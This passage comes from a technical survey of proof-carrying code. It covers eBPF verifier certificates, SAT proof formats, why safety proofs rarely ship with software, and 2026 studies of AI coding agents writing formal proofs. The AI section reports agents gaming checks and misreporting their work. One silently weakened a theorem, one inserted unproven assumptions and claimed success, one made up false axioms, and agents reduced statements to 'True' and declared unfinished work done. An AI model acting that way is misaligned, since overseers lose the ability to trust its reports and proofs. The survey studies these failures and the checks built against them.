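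Sun answered that the files included many duplicates, and he gave further cases. In one, a program tests a shifted copy of a number to check that the number is at most 499, and later uses the original to index a 501-byte table. The verifier does not infer the original's limit from the test on the copy. Sun thought such cases would be hard to fix with small improvements. He conceded that many failures had similar causes, and he had only a rough classification by error message.

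Linux does not seem to have adopted the framework since. Cai and colleagues had to apply BCF's patches to a pre-release version of Linux 6.19 for their tests, so that version did not include it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for a kernel developers' conference in October 2026, still describes Linux's verifier as both finding and checking its proofs inside the kernel. Neither source rules out that developers merged some supporting part of the work.

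### Thirteen errors in a small checker

Cai and colleagues started to formalise BCF's checker and found 13 bugs in it. Some made the kernel read or write memory out of bounds. Others made the checker accept a proof step's conclusion without checking it. Such steps were common in valid proofs, making up 7.2 percent of all steps in the kernel tests on 361 of BCF's programs, and the 33-step proof above contains one.

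One false rule, for multiplication, decides whether y × a < x × a by testing whether x and y differ, a is not zero, and "y < x" and "a > 0" are both true or both false. This is correct for ordinary integers but can fail in eight-bit arithmetic. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0, so the comparison is true but the test gives false. The rule should also require the products to fit in the available bits, much as Necula and Lee's rule for addition and subtraction does. Using the false rule, Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepts for any condition, and they confirmed that a kernel with BCF accepts forged certificates. The patches offered BCF only to privileged users, which limits the danger.

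Cai and colleagues' replacement, Keel, accepts the same certificates. They wrote a checker in Lean and proved it sound, then proved that a C version does the same thing, never misuses memory, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Each rewriting rule sits in a table with its own proof, so adding a rule doesn't change the C functions. The proof that the C version matches the Lean version is 52,398 lines long. They developed it with AI tools, and Lean checked it. Keel loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 program files as BCF and checked certificates 1.3 times as fast overall.

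BCF and Keel both leave the original verifier in the trusted computing base, since it still accepts most programs unaided and constructs the conditions for the rest. They reduce the number of safe programs that the kernel rejects but do not fix the verifier's soundness errors, and BCF's unverified checker added new ones.

### Proofs for whole eBPF programs

Other designs would replace the verifier's search altogether. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) proposed in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* that user space prove each program safe and the kernel only check the proof. Their system, Exoverifier, used general proof objects based on a Lean model of eBPF, which brings it close to foundational proof-carrying code. It could have accepted any program with a safety proof. Cai and colleagues report that the proofs were very large and that the project ended.

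*A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza, Zavalía and colleagues, 2025) uses types as the evidence. Its tool, VeRefine, infers a type for each register at each point in the program, and the types can contain arithmetic. Suppose a pointer starts s bytes into a network packet, with s between 0 and 4. The program adds 8 to the pointer and checks that the result is not past the packet's end. A type that contains s records that start + s + 8 is within the packet, so an eight-byte read at the original pointer is safe. With plain ranges, the check establishes only that start + 8 is within the packet, which is not enough when s is 4.

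On 420 public benchmarks, VeRefine verified about as many programs as Prevail, a user-space verifier for eBPF, in a fraction of the time. The benchmarks measure VeRefine's search for types, which would happen in user space. Hamza and colleagues say that a checker could easily validate the inferred types in linear time. VeRefine's type language is narrower than Exoverifier's logic, so some safe programs will have no type.

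*VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, describes a tool chain that can go beyond the standard safety properties but requires more work from programmers, who must annotate their C code. A verifier proves the annotated program correct, and a special compiler carries the annotations and proofs down to bytecode for a small checker to validate.

Fink's group at the Technical University of Munich wants a restricted certificate that contains loop invariants, pointer bounds and relations between values. The checker would confirm the loop invariants much as in Touchstone's array-sum example. The group has an early prototype for a subset of eBPF. Fink calls the safety policy a central problem because it must cover helper functions and kernel-managed resources, which change with the kernel.

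### Certificates from SAT solvers

Sun notes that BCF's checker would in theory need only two rules. The first translates operations on machine words into formulas about single bits. SAT solvers work with formulas written as lists of *clauses*, and at least one alternative in each clause must be true. The second rule, *resolution*, combines clauses such as "x or y" and "x or not y" into "x". Only a report that no solution exists needs a proof, since anyone can test a proposed solution.

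LRAT, a certificate format from 2017, stores such proofs. This formula has four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each combination of values for x and y breaks one of them. An LRAT certificate shows this in two lines, with 1 for x, 2 for y and 0 to end each list:

5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0

The first line adds clause 5, "x", and cites clauses 1 and 2. The checker first assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. The second line adds clause 6, which has no alternatives and so can never be true. It cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and this makes clause 4 false. The four original clauses therefore have no solution.

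An older format, DRAT, omits the citations, so its checker has to search for the relevant clauses, possibly among millions. An untrusted program can add the citations afterwards, and some solvers now write them directly. The citations serve the same purpose as the oracle bits in Necula and Rahul's system, and a wrong one can only cause the checker to reject the proof. Both formats also let a solver add certain clauses that do not follow from the others, as long as a formula that had solutions still has at least one. Solvers use these steps for simplifications that would require very long proofs with resolution alone. Researchers have proved LRAT checkers correct in several proof assistants.

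The organisers of the SAT Competition, which ranks solvers on thousands of runs, introduced tracks with compulsory proofs in 2013 and later required proofs in the main track. Before that, they could show that a report of "no solution" was false only if they had a solution from elsewhere. With proofs, an author can add an aggressive optimisation to a solver, and if it has a bug, the solver loses points instead of corrupting the results.

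The certificates can be very large. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that however the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are divided into two groups, one group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A better solver can't always find a short resolution proof, because Armin Haken showed in 1985 that for some simple families of formulas every such proof is exponentially long.

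Hardware designers use SAT solvers to check that an optimised circuit computes the same function as the original. The solver looks for an input on which the two differ, so if it wrongly reports that there is none, a fault in the chip would go undetected. A checkable certificate for the solver's answer guards against that error, but not against errors in the program that translated the circuits into clauses.

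To prove a statement about machine words, Lean's bv_decide command translates it into clauses, runs the CaDiCaL solver outside Lean, and checks the resulting LRAT certificate. The checker has a correctness proof in Lean, but it runs as compiled code for speed, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted computing base.

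## Why general safety proofs rarely ship with software

Researchers documented the technical obstacles to proof-carrying code as they met them. Economic explanations are also plausible, but they rest more on inference.

### The researchers' own account

In a 2004 invited talk, *What's the future for proof-carrying code?*, Greg Morrisett, one of the designers of typed assembly language, recalled the method's appeal to systems programmers. It accepted any code that came with a proof, so in principle safe code did not have to be slower. After eight years of work, he thought researchers were still "very far" from delivering those benefits. He thought the hardest questions were which policies to enforce and how the producer generates a proof.

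McKinley's *20 Years of the ACM SIGPLAN Conference on Programming Language Design and Implementation* (2004), a volume of selected papers from a leading conference, reprinted the Touchstone paper with a retrospective by Necula and Lee, so neglect by researchers does not explain why general safety proofs rarely ship with software.

Choosing a policy is hard for anything beyond memory safety. For example, the standard formal rule against leaking secrets, *non-interference*, requires that a program's public output not depend on secret data at all. A login program breaks this rule because the reply "wrong password" depends on the stored password. The policy therefore needs exceptions, and someone has to judge how much each may reveal. The lecture slides of Pierce (2003), in *Types and Programming Languages*, call the strict rule "overly paranoid" and list loosening it as an open challenge.

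The difficulty of choosing a safety policy explains only part of why proofs rarely ship with software. Almost every consumer wants programs that do not corrupt memory, and Necula and Lee had written down rules for that by 1996, yet most native programs still arrive without a proof that they follow such rules.

A bigger reason is that proofs are hard to generate. Morrisett (2005), in *Open Problems with Certifying Compilation*, observed that proof-carrying code moves the hard work from the consumer to the producer but does not remove it. Certifying compilers solve the problem for simple policies and type-safe source languages, but he pointed out that most code that needs to be trustworthy is written in C or C++.

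In C, a function that sums an array receives an address and a number, and their types do not show that the number is the array's length. The compiler therefore has no basis for proving that the function stays within the array unless a programmer supplies one. A Java array stores its length. MOBIUS's *Scenarios for Proof-Carrying Code* (2006), a report from a European project on mobile phones, saw "little hope" of proof-carrying platforms that contain traditional C libraries, even though C was the dominant language for reusable libraries. The seL4 project later proved a C kernel correct, but the proof was far longer than the code.

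Rewriting everything in a safe language would not have solved the problem. In a 2007 talk abstract, Morrisett noted that a modern Java run-time system contained well over half a million lines of error-prone C, and that Java's types give only a fairly weak guarantee.

### Proving a limit on memory use

A single policy beyond type safety could take years of work. *Mobile Resource Guarantees*, by Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues, describes an earlier three-year European project to attach proofs about memory use to Java bytecode, so that the owner of a handheld device could know that a downloaded program would fit in memory.

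The system keeps unused memory cells on a *free list*. A piece of code has type (m, n) if, when it starts with at least m free cells, it ends with at least n. If one piece has type (m, n) and the next has type (n, k), the two in sequence have type (m, k).

A function can reverse a list by taking the first cell off the old list, returning that cell to the free list, and building a new cell with the same element at the front of the result. It then calls itself on the rest of the old list.

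| Part of the function | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build the new cell | (1, 0) | uses one free cell |
| Call itself on the rest | (0, 0) | the type claimed for the whole function |
| Both in sequence | (1, 0) | the rule for sequences |
| Take the old cell apart, then do both | (0, 0) | the old cell supplies the free cell |

The last line matches the claim, so the function can reverse a list of any length without new memory. The compiler finds such types automatically and translates them into a proof about the bytecode. These types only count cells, and do not stop a program from freeing a cell it still needs. To track memory limits that depend on the input, Sannella and colleagues had to rule out such programs, and chose a restrictive rule that lets a program use each variable only once.

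They had deliberately avoided the usual design of a condition generator and separate prover because, in their experience, verification conditions became too complex for a proof assistant to solve automatically, even for simple properties. The type system solved the problem for memory use, but a policy on anything else would need its own type system. Certificates were 22 to 32 percent of the size of the code, close to the 20 percent that Sannella and colleagues say people commonly quote as acceptable. To check them, the consumer had to run the whole Isabelle proof assistant, which was reasonable for a prototype on powerful computers but not for a phone of the time.

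### Costs, benefits and substitutes

The economic explanations combine documented facts with inferences about people's motives.

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Producers pay and consumers gain | The producer has to find the proof | Producers saw too little benefit to do so |
| Substitutes cost less | Consumers used signing, isolation and safe languages | They chose these because of cost |
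| The gain in speed is small | Packet filters ran 25 percent faster than versions with software fault isolation | Most programs would gain less |
| Proofs go out of date | A changed program may need a new certificate | The upkeep discouraged producers |

Some consumers have successfully demanded evidence, so the fact that producers do the work while consumers benefit cannot by itself explain why general safety proofs are rare. Java 7 required stack maps in new class files, and the SAT Competition required proofs. Java compilers and SAT solvers could produce this evidence automatically, and programmers had no other way to get onto the platform or into the contest. A consumer that demanded general safety proofs in 2000 would have had to reject almost all existing software. Individual consumers therefore had little reason to go first, and producers had little reason to write proofs that nobody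 requested.

Isolation, one of the substitutes for safety proofs, sometimes slowed programs down. In 1997 Necula called sockets and processes "extremely expensive" ways to protect an ML program from foreign code, and Wahbe and colleagues had made a similar complaint. But isolation took less labour, since an operating system can put an existing C program in its own process without anyone proving anything about it. The slower calls between processes matter little for programs that interact with the rest of the system only occasionally.

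That gain was valuable for packet filters, which run so often that the time saved soon exceeds the time spent checking their proofs. Most untrusted code runs less often, and few producers would write a proof for the small gain it would bring. If an application spends a tenth of its time in a downloaded extension, for example, making the extension 25 percent faster cuts the extension's time by a fifth and the application's total time by only 2 percent.

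Updates create more work. MOBIUS worked out how a producer might avoid sending a complete new certificate with every release. In one of its schemes, the certificate is a table of facts about each procedure. Suppose the table states that one procedure returns a number from 0 to 9, and another procedure uses that number to index an array of ten elements. If an update only removes code from the first procedure, the statement is still true and the old certificate still works. If the update adds a case that returns 12, the statement is false, so the producer must send new entries and the consumer must recheck the changed procedure and every procedure that depends on it. The scheme assumed that the safety policy stayed the same.

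Large programs also combine parts from several producers, who may each change their part separately. The consumer then needs a proof about the whole program, built from proofs about its parts. In simple cases, each part's preconditions and postconditions are enough, but MOBIUS described the general problem as challenging and still under active research.

Updates are less of a problem with a certifying compiler, because recompiling the program produces a new certificate. Upkeep takes a lot of work mainly when a person has to repair the proof, so upkeep as an explanation depends largely on how hard proofs are to generate.

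### MOBIUS

MOBIUS, a project funded by the European Commission from 2005 to 2009, tried to bring proof-carrying code to consumers' devices. Its partners included France Télécom, SAP, and universities and institutes across Europe. The project targeted the small version of Java that ran on mobile phones, which was available on more than a billion devices. Its final poster lists the policies it aimed to support, including limits on processor time, memory and text messages, and rules about who could learn a user's contacts or diary entries.

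The project developed different kinds of certificate, with a tradeoff between the range of policies they can express and how easily proofs can be generated automatically. A general logic can express almost any policy, but according to the poster, finding a proof in one requires human intervention. Types and automatic program analysis produce certificates without human help, but each new property needs its own type system or analysis.

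In *MOBIUS* (2005), Barthe, the project's coordinator, initially promised a security architecture "dispensing with centralized trust entities". Necula and Lee had also stressed in 1996 that a kernel could check a proof without cryptography or outside authorities. But in 2006, MOBIUS gave high priority to a design with a trusted intermediary, such as a phone company. In this *wholesale* design, the producer sends the program and its certificate to the intermediary, which checks the certificate and signs the program. The phone checks only the signature.

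The 2006 report gives practical reasons for the change. A phone might be able to check only the simplest certificates, and so enforce only weak policies. A server could check larger ones and reuse the result when many phones requested the same program. Producers would also send full certificates to a few servers instead of to every phone.

The phone then depends on the server, so if someone breaks into the server or its checker has a bug, many phones may run unsafe code. Signature schemes can also fail in other ways. The report cites a 2001 Microsoft security bulletin about digital certificates issued in error by VeriSign, a company that vouches for the owners of signing keys. Wholesale checking still has an advantage over an ordinary signature, because anyone who doubts the intermediary can get the original proof and check it again.

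MOBIUS produced much of the research it had planned. *The MOBIUS Proof Carrying Code Infrastructure* describes executable checkers with formal proofs of correctness, for both the wholesale design and *retail* checking on the consumer's own device. Jensen's *Proof compression and the Mobius PCC architecture for embedded devices* reports results from on-device checking and ways to make certificates smaller. The MOBIUS list of deliverables ends in September 2009 with on-device checking and an evaluation on case studies, led by France Télécom.

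Neither that list nor the European Commission's project record on CORDIS mentions a commercial deployment. This is only modest evidence that no company used the system, because such records often omit what happens after a project ends. Phones of the kind MOBIUS targeted already had an alternative. The Java Community Process's *The Recommended Security Policy* sorted downloaded programs into protection domains and set rules for permissions, for notifying users and for checking whether an authority had revoked a signing certificate.

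MOBIUS was also unlucky in its timing. It had concentrated on Java phones, which iPhones and Android phones displaced soon after Apple opened its App Store in 2008. The project's lack of visible adoption may therefore be due as much to the decline of that platform as to proof-carrying code itself.

Researchers remained interested. The University of Edinburgh's *Mobility and Security Group*, a MOBIUS partner, worked from 2013 to 2016 on using machine-checkable evidence to make Android app stores more secure. *DCert* (2018) again proposed splitting the work between a heavy analyser on an ordinary computer and a light checker on the phone. The checker makes one pass to confirm a claim about how data flows through an app, taking time proportional to the app's size.

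### Cedilla Systems

Cedilla Systems, the company behind the Special J compiler, is a more direct test of commercial demand, but there seems to be no published account of its sales, its customers or how it ended. Any explanation of its fate is therefore a guess. Colby and colleagues presented the compiler's architecture in 2000, and Lee's research group was still using the compiler in 2004.

One likely difficulty was that Cedilla needed both software producers and device makers to adopt its tools. Producers gained from the Special J compiler's proofs only if their customers' devices ran Cedilla's checker, and device makers gained from the checker only if enough producers used Special J. By contrast, an ordinary Java virtual machine ran bytecode from any producer who used a standard compiler.

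### Success under other names

Some researchers thought the idea had already succeeded. Pierce wrote in his 2003 slides, under the heading "PCC Hits the Big Time", that proof-carrying code was "already taking over" as a standard format for exchanging and installing code over the network. He counted Java and C# as simple instances, because a type derivation is a proof and type annotations let the consumer reconstruct it. The 2006 MOBIUS report likewise called the stack maps in Java for small devices the most successful and widely deployed use of proof-carrying code.

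Pierce's reading matches the idea's origins. Necula and Lee ended their 1996 paper by tracing the idea to type systems, particularly that of Standard ML, which has a formal theorem that every type-correct program is safe.

Morrisett's assessment a year later was gloomier mostly because he used a different standard, asking whether consumers had received the benefits that general proofs promised. Java's annotations do not provide those benefits, because consumers still need many run-time checks, must trust the translator and are limited to a single fixed policy. Pierce was right about the form of the evidence, but the record supports Morrisett on the benefits.

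In the surviving uses, the owner of a platform or the organiser of a competition fixes one property for everyone, so producers don't have to negotiate a policy with each consumer. The evidence comes from a tool the producer already uses, such as a compiler that records types or a SAT solver that logs each clause it derives. In WebAssembly and Native Client, the rules also restrict the form of the code, which makes much of the evidence unnecessary.

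Small certificates help on phones and in browsers, but they are not essential. Some SAT proofs take up terabytes, and researchers accept this because the solver produces the proof automatically and the answer matters to them. Adoption did not require a flawless checker either. In 2004, Adam Gowdiak showed that a missing check on jump instructions let a malicious program pass verification on Nokia phones, but Java's designers still extended stack maps to ordinary class files two years later.

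Pierce's slides also quote a remark, attributed to the computer scientist Tom Melham, that formal methods will have no impact until people who don't understand them can use them. Java programmers can ship stack maps without knowing they exist, because the compiler generates them. To ship a proof that a C program sends at most ten text messages, a programmer has to state that policy formally, supply the loop invariants, and repair the proof whenever a change to the program breaks it.

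## How well AI systems write proofs about code

In 2026 several groups used *coding agents* for parts of the producer's work on specifications and proofs. These are language models that can edit files, run a compiler or proof checker and respond to its error messages, sometimes for hours without help. When given a clear statement to prove, agents finished proofs in days or weeks that would probably have taken experts months. They did much worse when they also had to decide what to prove.

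### A compiler proof in five days

CertiCoq compiles programs written in the language of the Rocq proof assistant. One stage converts them to *administrative normal form* (ANF), which names every intermediate result. For example, `f (g x)` becomes `let r = g x in let s = f r in s`. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to prove this stage correct in Rocq.

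The agent had a similar proof to work from. CertiCoq can use a continuation-passing stage instead of the ANF one, and in 2021 Paraskevopoulou and Anvay Grover published a correctness proof for that stage, which had taken several months. Someone had also begun an ANF proof by hand and given up after about 1,200 lines. The agent first tried to complete this fragment and got stuck, so Paraskevopoulou had it start over and follow the 2021 proof.

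The theorem states that if a source program finishes with some value, the compiled program finishes with the corresponding value. Proving this requires a more general statement about pieces of programs. Compiling "let x = e₁ in e₂" produces code C₁ for e₁, then code C₂ for e₂. The proof about C₁ is useful here only if it holds whatever code comes next. The agent's first version of the theorem left out that condition, and Paraskevopoulou had to point it out. The agent then worked through the thirteen cases of the main proof, marking gaps and filling them later.

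Paraskevopoulou sent 114 messages. Many only named the next task or told the agent to carry on, but a few contained mathematical ideas, such as how to handle a list in which the same variable occurs twice. She wrote no proofs herself, apart from correcting two commands near the end of one file. Her figures for time and length depend on what they count:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 96 hours | The period covered by saved versions of the proof |
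| 90.2 hours | Time from the first to the last logged event of each day, over five days |
| 62.6 hours | Running time without gaps of more than 30 minutes |
| 7,783 lines | All four parts of the ANF proof; the same parts of the 2021 proof have 5,294 |
| About 6,000 lines | The main theorem, "several" auxiliary lemmas and supporting definitions; the matching figure for the 2021 proof is about 4,200 |

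The most worrying failure concerned programs that run forever. The 2021 proof handles them by showing that if the source program is still running after f steps, the compiled program is still running after at least f steps. This argument fails for ANF because compilation can shorten a run. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language and two in the compiled code. The agent removed the "at least f" bound from the statement and used zero as the number of steps, without mentioning the change. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker statement was true. The change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem.

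The agent later identified the cause and produced the counterexample with three steps and two, but it could not fix the proof. The finished theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate, so it does not rule out a compiler bug that makes an endless program stop.

Comparing five days with several months overstates the agent's advantage, because the 2021 work included inventing the proof method. Nobody recorded the human hours spent on the ANF proof. Paraskevopoulou attributes the success to the template, a capable model and an expert who could give targeted guidance, and leaves open what happens when one of them is missing.

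### Security software in SPARK

In the CertiCoq study, the compiler stage already existed, but in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote the programs as well as the proofs. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, used SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for formal analysis. SPARK's tool GNATprove computes verification conditions from the code and its contracts (preconditions and postconditions) and passes them to SMT solvers. The agents used GPT-5.5 at first and Claude Opus 4.8 later, with no visible change in quality.

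The result was 77,700 lines of code, including encryption routines, network protocols and a chat client. GNATprove proved all 49,280 verification conditions. Philipp gave strategic hints and reviewed the work but wrote no code or proofs for the agents' modules. A person wrote the collection's hash map, which accounts for 5,039 of the conditions.

The number of conditions is a poor measure of what the proofs establish. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange, they show that the code computes the function defined by a mathematical model. For the post-quantum encryption and signature schemes and the network protocols, they show only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads. Touchstone produced a similar guarantee automatically in 1998, though for much simpler programs.

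Several defects got past the proofs. The SSH standard derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every verification condition still held, and the opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed. In another case, an encoder for the FrodoKEM scheme packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. The standard test vectors for the larger sets exposed the error.

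The agent also tried to get around the checks. Early on, when it could not prove some conditions, it inserted statements that make GNATprove assume a fact without proof, and reported success. Philipp found this in review and forbade it. Later, the agent used a setting that excludes code from proof altogether. Philipp did not ban the setting outright because some modules legitimately need it.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable work by hand. The estimate is based on one scheme, FrodoKEM. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and prove a comparable version, while supervising the agent took about six hours, a ratio of 40. Including review and the preparation of the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only". A more experienced developer would have narrowed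 the gap.

### Two cryptographic libraries

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal relies on. The library's developers had verified it with Verus, which generates conditions from Rust code and checks them with an SMT solver. Sun and colleagues replaced proofs in a copy of the library with gaps that Verus accepts provisionally, then asked an agent to fill the gaps.

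In their first system, Sun and colleagues instructed the agent not to add axioms or break other modules. After 52.2 hours and $1,452 of computing, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of the library's conditions. An audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had made up, and 10 of those axioms were false. Under one of them, any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve, with no preconditions. Five other proofs worked in their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere. When the researchers gave the same model fresh sessions, it proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45. They concluded that the model had been capable of the proofs all along and that very long sessions had degraded its work.

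The first system had enforced only one rule mechanically, the ban on changing the specification, and the agent never broke it in 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore turned the others into automatic checks too. Their new system, CryptoProver, runs the agent in rounds and accepts a module only if Verus passes, no gaps remain and the round clears these checks:

| Check | Rejects a round in which the agent |
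|---|---|
| Gap count | filled no gap |
| Axioms | added an axiom |
| Specification | changed the fixed specification |
| Other modules | left an edited file, or the surrounding area, failing to verify |
| Tools | edited the verifier's settings or CryptoProver itself |
| Version history | read old source code, which might contain the human proof |
| Frozen files | edited a file that the experiment had fixed |
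| Forbidden features | used a Verus feature that skips a proof |

The agent had more to do in the main experiment. Sun and colleagues supplied the Rust code, the contracts of its public functions, and a library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms, and they chose the order of the modules. The agent had to invent the specifications of the internal steps and prove them. One specification was false at first because it did not require coordinates to be reduced modulo the prime p, so it failed for a point with x = 0 and y = p + 1. The agent corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample exposed the mistake.

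With CryptoProver, Claude Fable 5 finished in 11.4 hours at a cost of $466.99. Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors, and the agent had added no axioms. Claude Opus 4.8 also finished, in 62.3 hours and for $856.55. Without CryptoProver's control program, search tools and checks, Claude Fable 5 stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it was done, but its version still had five compiler errors and two failed verifications.

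Proving a second library, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher with no earlier proof, took one 15-minute round and cost $4.14. People had first written a formal version of the cipher's standard, and the proof covers only the portable code, not the faster versions for particular processors.

The library's original developers spent five months on their verification with a team of three, but their work included producing much of what CryptoProver was given. Sun and colleagues call their experiments "existence results" because they did not repeat them enough times to estimate an average. They also tuned the system on curve25519-dalek and chose both libraries partly because the libraries suited the method. The proofs show that the code computes what its contracts specify, but they don't cover timing leaks or the security of the cryptography itself.

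### When nobody supplies the specification

Most programming tasks begin with a description in ordinary language. In *SWE-PROOF* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from real issues reported to Python projects. The benchmark normally accepts a fix if it passes a hidden set of tests. Ma and colleagues added a formal specification, a reference solution and a proof to each task.

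One issue was that the plotting library matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms because it computed the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires that every point lie within the limits and that each limit touch at least one point. Proving everything the fix depends on would be impractical, so *SWE-PROOF* describes existing functions with axioms, which Ma and colleagues tested on many inputs. The proof is about a version of the fix written in Lean or another verifiable language, and language models judge whether the Python patch matches that version.

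| What the agent received | Passed the hidden tests | Also had a verified version matching the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | not applicable |
| The issue, with instructions to write a specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% | not applicable |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. In the second row, the two columns come from separate runs, so the rate could be slightly higher on the stricter test.

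Ma and colleagues also had language models search for inputs on which the unaided agent's accepted patches behaved differently from the human fix. This lowered the pass rate from 85.0 to 58.2 percent. They describe the difference as about a quarter of the accepted patches, but 26.8 points out of 85 is closer to a third. Some of these patches may be reasonable alternatives where the issue left the behaviour open, so the number of wrong patches among those the search caught is probably lower.

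Writing its own specifications did not help the agent, because they were often poor. Only 56 percent passed an audit, and the most common fault was covering too little. A specification might describe only one of the three functions involved in a fix, so a verified solution could still be wrong in the other two. The specifications failed the audit for 92 percent of the issues the agent did not resolve and 51 percent of those it did.

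Correct specifications helped a great deal, but they also revealed information about the fix. Ma and colleagues had built them with access to the human fix and the hidden tests. They screened out clues to the solution, but a few specifications still revealed more than the issue did. Knowing the location of the fix accounts for about three of the ten points gained. The rest of the gain came from having a precise statement of what the program should do.

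### Benchmarks for verified code

Benchmark scores decline in the same way when tasks give the model less to work with. DafnyBench removes loop invariants and other hints from programs in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. The model must restore enough hints for the verifier to accept the program, without changing its specification. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that the best score rose from about 68 percent in the original study to about 89 percent for a single newer model, and that the models together solved about 96 percent.

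*AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that solved 725 of 782 programs (92.7 percent) with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeated attempts with the verifier's feedback helped a lot. GPT-5.5 solved 54.6 percent on its first try and 88.9 percent as part of the agent, which could make up to 15 attempts. But on LCB-Pro-Dafny, a benchmark that requires writing new verified programs, *AxDafny* reports success on only 28.0 percent of the hard tasks.

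Success rates were lower still in the end-to-end setting of the VeriContest benchmark. For its problems from the programming site LeetCode, *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites 5.51 percent for GPT-5.5, the best published result, and 1.88 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are compatible with the results of the long runs on cryptographic code, where the agent had hours to work, a large library of proved facts, and contracts written by people. They suggest that success with a well-prepared library is a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed on a new problem.

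### Proofs the size of seL4 and CompCert

Researchers now test language models on the seL4 kernel's existing proofs. *PROMISE* (2026) says these are hard because a model has to find relevant facts in a very large collection, reason across several levels of description, and produce proofs that stay valid as the code changes. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two general reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4 but misused wp, a proof command that seL4's proofs depend on. In that paper's system, a specially trained model proposes one step at a time, and the system repairs faulty steps with fixed rules and runs each step in Isabelle. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) also applies language models to seL4.

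Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor.

One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorems covers console output. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages. This has to hold across several processor cores, interrupts and sudden power failures. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so they suggest running xv6 in an emulator to check that it responds. They have not proved that processes keep making progress or that one process's secrets cannot leak to another.

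The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with about 27 for the 2009 proof of seL4. Much of the difference arises because the xv6 proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a model of the processor that includes its caches, page tables and interrupts, whereas the 2009 proof stopped at C. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework, helped design the intermediate specifications and wrote instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as their paper.

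In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. One expert directed many parallel agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first, then rebuilt the proofs. The expert sent 1,071 messages and proposed a technical solution in only three of them. The automated phase left 471 of the 4,908 proof obligations unproved, and the agents then proved these in sessions guided by the expert.

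Wang and colleagues first audited the translated statements before most of the proof work began, and found 1,091 that the agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. Lean had accepted all of them. The team spent about 59 percent of the recorded computing on reviewing and repairing definitions and statements. They also compared the Lean and Rocq compilers on 18,807 programs with optimisation turned on, and the intermediate code was identical after each of the nine stages they checked, but they did not prove that the two versions match.

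### Source code or the program that runs

A code consumer needs a guarantee about the machine code it receives, but most of these theorems describe something earlier.

| Project | What the theorem describes | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| CertiCoq | One translation between intermediate languages | Any unverified later stages and the C compiler |
| SPARK software | Ada source code | The GNAT/GCC compiler |
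| Cryptographic libraries | Rust source code | The Rust compiler |
| *SWE-PROOF* | A model of a Python fix | The match between the model and the Python code |
| CompCert4Lean | Translation from parsed C to assembly code | The parser, assembler and linker |
| xv6 | The bytes of the compiled kernel | The match between the hardware model and a real computer |

The xv6 theorem is the closest to proof-carrying code, because it is about the compiled code and so doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. For example, one xv6 function divides the distance between two addresses by 360. GCC avoids a slow division by shifting the number right three places, which divides it by 8, and then multiplying by 0x4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5. That constant times 45 is 1 modulo 2<sup>64</sup>, so the multiplication divides by 45 if the shifted number is a multiple of 45. The proof had to establish that this shortcut is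 correct here, whereas a proof about the C code would have relied on the compiler to get it right.

For the other projects, a separate step could check that the binary matches the source. The seL4 researchers did this with translation validation, which suits C code better than a Python program that runs in an interpreter.

### Cost and upkeep

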